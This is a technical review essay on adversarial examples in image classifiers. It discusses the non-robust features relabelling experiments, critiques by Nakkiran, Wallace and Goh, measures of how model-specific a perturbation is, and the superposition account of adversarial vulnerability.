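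The choice of measure can even reverse which frequencies an attack seems to change most. Photographs have much more energy at low frequencies, so *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measures how much an attack changes each frequency's strength as a percentage of its original value. If a photograph has a strength of 1,000 at a low frequency and 10 at a high one, adding 5 to each changes them by 0.5% and 50%, so the attack looks almost entirely high-frequency even though the absolute changes are equal. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) also compares perturbed images with the originals band by band, using wavelets, which are short, localised waves. It finds perturbations mainly in the finer parts of the low-frequency bands, which does not fit a simple division into high and low.

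Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of what a perturbation spectrum can explain, in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They studied networks whose training had encouraged them to match activity in the human visual cortex, which made them more robust. They used each network's perturbation spectrum to measure which frequencies it relies on, and found that robustness rose with the share of energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98). People depend heavily on this band to recognise objects, so it seemed a promising explanation for the networks' robustness.

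Shao and colleagues then trained new networks on images in which they had scrambled the information outside chosen frequency bands. Training networks to rely on the 28–56 band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training them to rely on low frequencies improved robustness only slightly, even though it shifted their spectra much more than the brain-based training had. Despite the near-perfect correlation, the frequency shift was a side effect of the brain-based training and did not cause the robustness.

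## Do perturbations carry features that other models can learn?

A perturbation's shape, location and frequency spectrum don't show whether its pattern predicts a class in ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this without examining the pattern. They trained new networks on images whose labels matched only the perturbations, then tested those networks on ordinary photographs. A network can do well on the photographs only if it has learned signals that they also contain.

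### Training on images with the wrong labels

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images with their correct labels.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, and use targeted PGD to perturb the image towards that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the new class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed, relabelled images, and test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

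For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with 100 PGD steps and a Euclidean budget of 0.5, which leaves the images looking unchanged. They chose each image's new class either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one in the list, so all the birds became "cats" and all the cats became "deer". They repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, with a budget of 3.

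| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks did far better, although to a person the labels in their training sets look wrong.

We would not expect this if attacks only exploited accidents of one network's weights. The earlier linear model, for example, has a large weight on a corner pixel that is black in every ordinary image. An attack would brighten that pixel, and a new network would learn that a bright corner means the new class. That rule would be useless on ordinary images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes essentially this argument in response to comments on the experiment in the online journal *Distill*.

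The experiment also gives some evidence about what the first network uses. The attack shows that the network responds to something in the perturbations, and the retraining shows that something in them varies with the class in ordinary photographs. If these are the same signals, the network's ordinary answers must partly depend on them. They may not be entirely the same, because the part of a perturbation that a new network learns from need not be the part that did most to fool the old one. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the first network depends on such signals. The 43.7% comes from a different network with a misleading training set, so it isn't the share of the first network's decisions that rest on non-robust features.

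*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features mislead standard networks on unmodified photographs, and identifies ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones. By itself, this is weak evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard networks, because any two networks will disagree on some images.

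### Why fixed relabelling is the stronger test

With fixed relabelling, the new network could easily learn the labels without using the perturbations. Every training image labelled "cat" shows a bird, so the visible shapes predict the new labels perfectly. A network that learned only these shapes would label a test photograph of a bird "cat". It would score close to 0% on the correct labels and close to 100% on labels shifted as in the training set. The actual network scored 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, so it learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible shapes.

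Random relabelling has no such safeguard, because a perturbation can also contain faint traces of robust features. In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the images labelled "cat" are half cats at 1.1 and half dogs at −0.9, so their average is 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A new network can learn from this small difference that high values mean "cat", which is correct for every ordinary image. If we instead swap the two labels, all the images labelled "cat" are dogs at −0.9, so despite the perturbation, the feature would lead a network to learn that low values mean "cat", which is wrong for ordinary images.

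*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much such leakage contributes. Goh trained a classifier that could use only ten linear features taken from a robust linear model of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% with random relabelling and 6.81%, worse than guessing, with fixed relabelling. Robust features therefore explain part of the result for random relabelling, but Goh found no sign that they explain the result for fixed relabelling.

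The leak may be larger than Goh's comparison of 23.5% with 88% suggests, because 88% matches the original result for the ImageNet groups, while the result for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so the linear features account for about a quarter of the improvement over chance. A deep network could probably extract more from robust features than a linear model can.

A control by Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They repeated the procedure with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, but attacks of this size rarely change that network's answers. Random relabelling still gave 25.2% accuracy, presumably because of leakage. Fixed relabelling gave 5.8% accuracy on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as we would expect if the new network had learned mainly from visible shapes.

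Fixed relabelling also helps with the gap in the definition of a non-robust feature. The definition includes mixtures of a robust, predictive quantity and a fragile, useless one. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh builds such a mixture from linear features of trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. An attack would change only the useless part, and the predictive part would still point to the original class. A network trained with fixed relabelling would then learn the wrong rule, so the 43.7% must have some other source.

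Goh also shows what that source might look like. A linear feature's correlation with the label under attack is its ordinary correlation minus a penalty. The penalty is the attack budget times the dual norm of the feature's weights, divided by the standard deviation of the feature's value. None of the main directions of variation in the truck and frog images was clearly both useful and non-robust. But when Goh added up many fragile directions, each only slightly useful, the resulting feature was both useful and non-robust. The invisible brightness signal described earlier also combines many weak clues.

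### The result depends on the attack

Two groups have repeated the fixed relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran (2019) did so in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, as a baseline for a modified attack. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions in 2026 and obtained 62.0% with random relabelling, close to the original 63.3%, and 33.4% with fixed relabelling.

| Fixed relabelling | Attacked network | Budget | Steps | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
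|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 100 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran | ResNet-18 | Euclidean, 2.5 | 10 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | ResNet-18 | Maximum, 8/255 | 10 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Not stated | Not stated | 33.4% | Not stated |

All four results are far above the score of a network that learned only visible shapes, so the basic finding holds. It is less certain that the new networks rely more on perturbations than on shapes. In Nakkiran's maximum-norm experiment, the new network predicted the shifted labels more often than the correct ones, so it relied more on visible shapes.

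We can't tell why from the table, because several settings change at once. Training length could matter too. Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training, because they couldn't use validation images with the wrong labels to decide when to stop. We should probably treat 43.7% as one result in a range, not as a property of CIFAR-10.

### Wrong labels without perturbations

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without perturbing any image. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs (passes through the data), reaching 63.1% test accuracy. The network then labelled all 50,000 training images, and Wallace kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A second network, trained only on these images with the first network's incorrect labels, classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

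Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, and that this learning does not require perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network must be learning the same features as the old one, as they had claimed. They say it can't be copying the old network's weights, because the experiment also works with different architectures. A half-trained network might label a horse on green grass a "frog" because many frogs appear against green backgrounds. The next network, trained on that error, then learns that green suggests a frog, which is true often enough to help.

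I find this reply convincing as an account of Wallace's result, but a green background can be a robust feature, so high accuracy after training on wrong labels is not specific evidence for non-robust features. Fixed relabelling avoids this problem because the new label depends only on the original class. Wallace kept images that the first network already put in the wrong class they were labelled with. Fixed relabelling keeps every image, so information about the first network can enter the training set only through the perturbations.

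### How perturbations can outweigh the images

It may still seem odd that changes too small to see can teach a network more than the pictures that contain them. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, explain this for a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. They assume that the training images are nearly perpendicular to one another, as high-dimensional data often are. After long training, such a network classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of

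$$g(z)=\sum_{n}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

where $x_n$ is a training image, $y_n$ is its label, $\langle x_n,z\rangle$ measures its similarity to $z$, and each weight $\lambda_n$ is positive. This sum is linear in $z$. The best Euclidean perturbation towards a label $t_n$ is therefore $\varepsilon t_n v$, where $v$ is the vector $\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k$ scaled to length 1. The perturbation looks like noise, but it is a blend of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

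Now train a new network on the perturbed images $x_n+\varepsilon t_n v$ with labels $t_n$. It classifies by the sign of

$$\sum_n\lambda'_n\,t_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle\;+\;\varepsilon\Big(\sum_n\lambda'_n\Big)\langle v,z\rangle,$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are its own positive weights. In the second term, each label appears twice, once in the perturbation and once as the training label, and $t_n^2=1$. All the perturbations therefore push in the same direction, towards the first network's answer. In the first term, random labels make the contributions of the images largely cancel. For a test image slightly similar to many training images, the perturbations' advantage grows with the square root of the number of training images.

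The theory covers random relabelling better than fixed relabelling. With two classes, fixed relabelling flips every label, so the images' effects on the classifier no longer cancel and together favour the wrong answer. To handle that case, Kumano and colleagues must also assume that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. Their proof does not separate robust from non-robust features, so it is compatible with the leakage that Goh measured.

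Kumano and colleagues also rule out the possibility that the new networks learn from natural features that happen to match the labels. For example, an image of a frog labeled "horse" might have a horse in the background. They added perturbations to images of pure noise, and the new networks still learned to classify natural images. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* extends the theory to wide networks and removes the restriction on the data.

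### Are these features useful for other kinds of learning?

Every network discussed so far learned from labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. The paper compares non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

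They tested this with a related training set, also from the original paper. To make each image, they started with an unrelated photograph and changed it slightly until a standard network's last-layer activations resembled those for a target image. The result kept the target's label. They trained networks on such images in four ways:

- supervised learning, which uses the labels;
- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent two altered copies of an image similarly;
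- masked-image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts;
- diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary images. The lowest of the four ratios on CIFAR-10 was 0.307. For images made in the same way with an adversarially trained network, it was 0.791. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

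The comparison with a backdoor seems wrong to me. A backdoor works only when the planted pattern is present, but the test photographs in the relabelling experiment had no added pattern. Whatever the new networks learned must occur naturally in those photographs.

Another possible explanation for the low ratios is that the perturbations' faint signal is hard to find without labels, however well it predicts the class. The last three methods learn their representations without labels, and the visible content of these training images is unrelated to the label. Representing the large, visible object helps a network fill in hidden parts of a photograph much more than representing a faint signal does. In supervised training, the labels teach the network to use that signal.

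Li and colleagues found stronger evidence when they reversed the roles. They made non-robust images with a contrastive network, and training on these images gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with supervised learning. The two methods evidently differ in which non-robust features they learn.

Perturbations also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks with the same architecture trained by different learning methods. The attack's objective partly explains this difference. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the perturbed image's representation away from the original's, reduced it to 33.2%.

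A supervised network can use a signal that a contrastive network would ignore, so the difference may not matter to someone interpreting that particular supervised network. But the results are evidence against treating "features of the data" as a fixed list that any learner would find.

### Perturbations that teach nothing useful

Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and that direction may include features of the class even if the attack doesn't need them. Nakkiran gives the example of a perturbation from "dog" to "plane" that makes the image bluer because planes often appear against the sky. To avoid such features, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18 networks, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, that differed from the attacked network $f$ only in their random starting weights. The modified attack lowers the loss

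$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target class $t$. The second keeps the other networks predicting the correct class $y$. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a network that was not among the ten, and used them to repeat the fixed relabelling experiment.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelling, correct labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
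|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Maximum norm, modified | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean, modified | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fooled the network it targeted almost every time, but its perturbations rarely transferred to other networks. A network trained on the perturbed images learned mainly the visible shapes, so it predicted the shifted labels and scored only 2.5% on the correct ones. Many model-specific perturbations therefore exist for a realistic network, even if ordinary PGD doesn't usually find them.

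The modified perturbations could still contain features of the data despite this result. Suppose every network uses a weighted sum of two predictive features, A and B, as evidence for the target class. The attacked network computes 3A + B, while the others compute 2A + 2B. An attack that raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1 raises the attacked network's score by 2 and leaves the others' unchanged. The attack acts entirely through features that all the networks use, but it doesn't transfer because the attacked network weights them differently.

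The second term of the loss rewards adding evidence for the original class as well as removing features of the target class. Relabelling then pairs that evidence with the shifted label, which would further lower accuracy on the correct labels. The 2.5% may therefore understate how much a neutral perturbation would teach.

Nakkiran also constructed a task in which vulnerability comes from overfitting. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve the task even under very large perturbations. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, perturbations with a maximum norm of 0.01 changed its predictions on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one epoch, so fitting the wrong labels evidently created the weakness.

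Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They argue that fixing the other weaknesses won't make a network robust because useful non-robust features exist, but say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from such features. They also see the failed transfer as support for their view. In the original paper, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed relabelling images, and the architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred perturbations. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they don't transfer and models don't learn from them.

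Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD added only a small trace of non-robust features, the new network would rely mostly on visible shapes. They cite their own scores of 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that it did not. This part of their reply is weaker because the new network did rely mostly on visible shapes in Nakkiran's maximum-norm baseline. The argument holds for the attack they used but not for all ordinary PGD attacks.

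### Measuring how model-specific a perturbation is

Nakkiran showed that model-specific perturbations exist, but not how often an ordinary attack produces them. To estimate that, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and averaged their output probabilities. Writing $\tilde f$ for this average, $x$ for the original image of class $y$ and $x'$ for the perturbed image that the attacked network assigns to class $t$, their score is

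$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation barely affects the other copies. A score of 1 means it changes their output as much as replacing the image with an ordinary one from the other class would.

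Suppose there are two classes and the copies classify every ordinary image with 99% confidence. A score of 0.10 then corresponds to a fall in confidence to about 95%, and a score of 0.55 corresponds to a fall to 50%. A threshold of 0.10 therefore picks out only the clearest model-specific perturbations, and many that score higher would still fail to fool the other copies.

Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD in the maximum norm and scored the successful perturbations. They did the same for a network trained with a sharpness-aware method, which searches for weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much.

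| Budget | Accuracy under attack, standard | Scores below 0.10, standard | Accuracy under attack, sharpness-aware | Scores below 0.10, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Almost two thirds of the successful perturbations against the standard network were clearly model-specific at a budget of 1/255, but almost none were at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks tend to exploit weaknesses of one network, while stronger ones mainly manipulate features of the data. They found the same trend on a dataset of house numbers.

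A very small perturbation that fools a network is indeed poor evidence about features that other networks share. But the fall from 64.3% to 0.2% doesn't show that the attack switched to a different kind of pattern, because the same pattern scores higher when it is stronger. Suppose a pattern lowers the copies' log-odds for the correct class by 1 at a budget of 1/255 and by 8 at 8/255. If their confidence starts at 99%, the weak version lowers it to 97% and the strong version to 3%, so the score rises from about 0.06 to 0.97. Scaling all the perturbations to the same size before scoring them would separate a change of pattern from a change of strength.

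The percentages also describe only the successful attacks. The network's clean accuracy was 94.1%, so the attack succeeded on about 28% of the images at 1/255 and about 90% at 3/255. Perturbations that were clearly model-specific therefore affected roughly 18% of all images at 1/255 and 36% at 3/255, so their number grew at first even though their share of successful attacks fell.

Adversarially trained networks need a larger perturbation budget for the same effect. At 8/255, such a network kept 61.6% accuracy, and 36.6% of successful perturbations scored below 0.10. The standard network at 1/255 had similar accuracy, but 64.3% of its successful perturbations scored below 0.10. This supports the view of Crawford and colleagues that adversarial training protects against model-specific perturbations as well as the manipulation of non-robust features.

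### Two checks on the score

A perturbation with a low score should also show other signs of containing no features of the data. Crawford and colleagues first repeated Nakkiran's retraining test. Retraining on perturbations made not to transfer gave 11.3% accuracy after random relabelling and 7.8% after fixed relabelling, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary perturbations.

They then applied data augmentation to the perturbed images, using the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. Training with these changes encourages a network to use features that survive them, so a perturbation made of such features should survive them too. With a budget of 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary perturbations still produced the target class after augmentation, compared with 3.9% of the non-transferable ones. With the non-transferable perturbations, the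 network returned to the correct class in 85.7% of cases.

The difference is large, but it may partly reflect the network's confidence. The non-transferable attack has to satisfy two conflicting demands, so it may leave the network with only slight confidence in the wrong class, and any disturbance could then change the prediction. Comparing perturbations that make the network equally confident would test this. In the meantime, augmentation is an easy first check because it doesn't require additional networks.

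### What sharpness-aware training changes

Ordinary training lowers the loss $L(w,x,y)$ at the current weights $w$. Sharpness-aware training solves

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\|<r}L(w+\nu,x,y)\Big],$$

where $\nu$ is a small change to the weights and $r$ limits its size. It resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights and not to the image. Crawford and colleagues tried it because the loss around non-transferable perturbations formed a narrow dip in their plots, while the loss around ordinary ones was about as smooth as around natural images.

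With sharpness-aware training, the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.10 at a budget of 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. To test whether the network's features had also become more robust, Crawford and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be when the attack followed the gradients of the other copies. The average Euclidean length was 0.38 for both standard and sharpness-aware networks, but 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. Sharpness-aware training thus seems to remove many model-specific weaknesses while leaving the shared features as fragile as before.

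However, the training method also affects the copies that define the score. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) measured how often two networks assigned the same class to points on planes through three training images. Two ResNet-18 networks with different seeds agreed on 83.7% of points after standard training and on 87.2% after sharpness-aware training. If the copies resemble the attacked network more closely, a perturbation will affect them more and score higher. The higher score would reflect a real reduction in model-specific behaviour, but the added agreement could come from the training method as much as from features of the data.

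### Does agreement come from the data or the architecture?

The interpretation of the score assumes that whatever networks with different seeds share comes from the data. Crawford and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when training runs vary a great deal. But networks can also agree for reasons unrelated to the data, since they have the same architecture, training method and training images.

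A model's architecture affects what it learns. Somepalli and colleagues found that convolutional networks of different designs divide up the space between images in similar ways, whereas transformers and fully connected networks trained on the same data divide it differently. As described earlier, Ortega Caro and colleagues found that networks with small shared filters favour high frequencies, while other networks trained on the same images do not.

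Some of these preferences exist before a network has seen any data. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) ranks input directions by how readily an architecture separates classes along them, without using training data. It traces much of the preference in convolutional networks to their pooling layers. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports that Movahedi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that such preferences persist through training. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (2018) suggested splitting a perturbation into parts that depend on the architecture, the data and noise. In that scheme, the architecture's part should work on every model with the same design, and Crawford's score would count it as a feature of the data.

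Models may also agree because they were trained on the same images. In Nakkiran's task with black and white squares, the weakness came from fitting wrong labels. Copies of the model trained on the same images would have to fit the same wrong labels, so they might well share some of the resulting weaknesses, even though the task has no non-robust features.

A high score therefore has at least two possible explanations. The perturbation may contain a signal that predicts the class in ordinary photographs, perhaps one that only some architectures can learn, as Engstrom and colleagues allow. Or every network of that design may respond to a pattern that predicts nothing. The relabelling experiment can distinguish these explanations because it ends with a test on ordinary images, where a meaningless pattern would not help. But it can do so only for a whole set of perturbations, whereas the score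 is appealing because it applies to one at a time.

Better controls would be fairly easy to add. One ensemble could contain different architectures trained on the same images, since a perturbation that affects it is unlikely to depend on a single architecture. Another could contain one architecture trained on separate samples of images, to make it unlikely that the perturbation depends on the errors of one training set. Neither control would rule out a weakness common to neural networks in general, such as superposition, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes as the cause of adversarial examples.

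## What a perturbation changes inside the network

The relabelling experiment tests whether perturbations contain something that other networks can learn, but not how a perturbation changes the attacked network's answer. To study that, researchers compare the network's activations on the original and perturbed images, though interpreting the differences is harder than measuring them. Hou and colleagues found that changing an image by about 1% could change the activations in a late layer of a standard network by almost 50%.

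### Adding and removing evidence

A targeted attack can succeed by raising the target class's score, by lowering the original class's score, or by doing both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the balance for small parts of an image. They divided perturbed ImageNet photographs into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and undid the perturbation in one square at a time. If undoing square $i$ raises the original class's score by $d_{0,i}$ and lowers the target's by $d_{t,i}$, its promotion-suppression ratio is

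$$r_i=\log_2\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}.$$

A small positive number replaces any effect that is zero or negative. Xu and colleagues call the perturbation in the square promotion-dominated if the ratio is above 1, which means that it helps the target class more than twice as much as it hurts the original class. They call it suppression-dominated if the ratio is below −1, and balanced if the ratio is in between.

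They applied four attacks to two standard networks and illustrated the three types with individual photographs. An attack from "howler monkey" to "paper towel" worked mainly by promotion, and one from "rhinoceros beetle" to "ambulance" worked mainly by suppression. In an attack from "catamaran" to "container ship", many squares did both. Suppression tended to occur where a heat map showed the evidence for the original class, and promotion where it showed the evidence for the target.

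Much of a perturbation was also unnecessary. One attack on a ResNet changed nearly all of the roughly 268,000 colour values in each image. When Xu and colleagues reran it on only the most influential squares of each image, it changed about 21,000 values and still succeeded every time. The perturbation's Euclidean length was almost the same, at 0.73 instead of 0.70.

The ratio has two weaknesses. Undoing one square at a time gives full credit to each of several squares that work only together, as in the earlier example with changes A and B. The ratio also changes if every class score shifts by the same amount, even though the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the perturbation in one square lowers the original class's score by 3 and raises the target's by 3, so it counts as balanced. In another network with identical probabilities, the same perturbation might lower every score by a further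 2. The original class's score would then fall by 5 and the target's would rise by 1, so the perturbation would count as suppression. Measuring each score relative to the average over all classes would solve this second problem.

### Concepts that appear and disappear

Xu and colleagues also examined individual units (channels of convolutional layers) in a ResNet-152. They labelled the units using network dissection, which calls a unit a "lamp" unit, for example, if the area where it is most active overlaps well with the area people have marked as a lamp. In an attack from "table lamp" to "studio couch", a lamp unit near the end of the network became less active and a sofa unit became more active. An early unit for the colour orange also weakened. In an attack from "airliner" to "seashore", an early unit for blue stayed active, which makes sense because both sky and sea are blue.

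These examples are easy to understand, but an attack that changes the label must change some units in the last layers, because those layers feed the class scores. A broader test by Xu and colleagues supports the examples. They ranked units by how much an untargeted attack changed the area where each unit was active. In most layers, the most sensitive units matched human concepts better than randomly chosen units did, and the link was stronger in deep layers.

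They then switched off ten sensitive units that matched recognisable concepts and measured accuracy again.

| Units switched off | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| Ten random units | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive, recognisable units | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

Accuracy under the longer attack more than doubled, so these units probably help the attack succeed. Clean accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points, so the units matter much more to the attack than to accuracy on clean inputs, although other units may have partly compensated for their loss. We can't tell whether it matters that the units match recognisable concepts, because Xu and colleagues did not switch off ten equally sensitive units that match no concept.

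Network dissection works only if a single unit matches a concept. A linear probe is more flexible because it is a simple classifier that detects the concept using all of a layer's activations. In a small, preliminary experiment, researchers trained probes on classifiers for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables, built on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. During an attack from "lemon" to "tomato", the last layer's probe for an oval shape gradually stopped detecting it, and its probe for a sphere began to respond. The sphere probes in the first and middle layers did not change. In an attack from "lemon" to "banana", the "yellow" probes' output stayed the same throughout the network.

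This suggests that the attack changes the network's later descriptions of the image but not its early ones. But the sphere probes were less accurate in early layers even on ordinary images, so their steady readings there are weak evidence that the attack left those layers unchanged. The late probes may also have measured the class instead of the shape. Nearly all tomatoes are round, so a probe could detect spheres well by detecting tomatoes, and it would then respond to any attack towards "tomato". The researchers were not confident that their probes measured the intended concepts. Probing for something that varies within a class, such as background colour, would be a better test.

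Even an accurate probe shows only that a layer contains some information. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rank the claims researchers make about features by strength. They put claims based on a successful probe near the bottom, and claims that require changing the feature and measuring the network's response near the top.

### When features share dimensions

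Superposition might explain why small changes to an image have such large effects inside a network. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Suppose the layer's activations are $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. Measuring feature $j$ along its own direction gives

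$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,v_j^\top v_i.$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the interference stays small. An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary images never contain. If 100 features each overlap feature $j$ by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for $j$.

A simple illustration, which is not the model in any of the papers below, shows how overlap can bring two classes closer together. Suppose two class directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, and a class's score is $h$ multiplied by its direction. If $h=w_1$, the scores are 1 and $c$. The gap of $1-c$ closes fastest along $w_2-w_1$, which has length $\sqrt{2-2c}$, so the shortest shift that makes the scores equal has length

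$$\frac{1-c}{\sqrt{2-2c}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

This is 0.71 if the directions are perpendicular and 0.45 if $c=0.6$. But the shift happens inside the network, and the pixel change needed to produce it depends on all the earlier layers.

### Experiments that change superposition or robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis give four lines of evidence that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability:

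- It could explain several known facts, including why perturbations look like noise and why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.
- In toy networks, increasing superposition makes attacks more effective.
- In toy networks, adversarial training reduces superposition.
- In ResNet-18, adversarial training appears to reduce superposition.

The theoretical argument is weak evidence by itself, because the theory of non-robust features explains many of the same facts. The experiments matter more.

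The toy networks follow a design by Elhage and colleagues from 2022. They compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them:

$$x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes small amounts of interference. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which between 10% and 100% of the features were present at a time. When features are rare, they seldom interfere, so the network packs more of them into the same space. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. This roughly counts features per dimension because the weight vector of a learned feature has a length close to 1.

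The attack changed each input by up to 10% of the average input length to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the network arranged features in pairs that point in opposite directions.

Critics of the earlier version of this experiment objected that rare features might affect vulnerability other than through superposition, because a network that represents more features gives an attacker more to exploit, whether or not their directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis answer a related concern about comparing networks on different data. They expect inputs with fewer active features to be harder to attack, because ReLU then blocks more of the gradient, so the true effect of superposition should be larger than the measured one. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment still changes the data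 and the superposition together.

Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by running the experiment in the other direction. They trained new networks on equal parts clean and adversarial inputs. At each level of feature density, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. The average interference between features was about twice as high in a non-robust network as in a robust one.

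Some of this difference might come from shorter feature directions. Critics of the original measure pointed out that it changes when the weights are multiplied by a constant, even in networks where this doesn't affect the answer. Defenders replied that scale matters in this toy network because the same weights both compress and reconstruct the input. Shortening every direction by 29% would still halve both the measure of superposition and the interference without changing any angle. But it would also halve the network's reconstructed values before it adds the constant $b$ and applies ReLU, so shorter directions probably don't explain the whole result. Gorton and Lewis found very similar arrangements of features before and after adversarial training, so comparing the angles would be useful.

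### What happens in a real network

Nobody knows the true features of ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis could not count them. They used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its entries are called latents, and ideally each corresponds to one feature. A common training loss is

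$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, $z$ lists the strengths of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using them. Another version allows only a fixed number of active latents.

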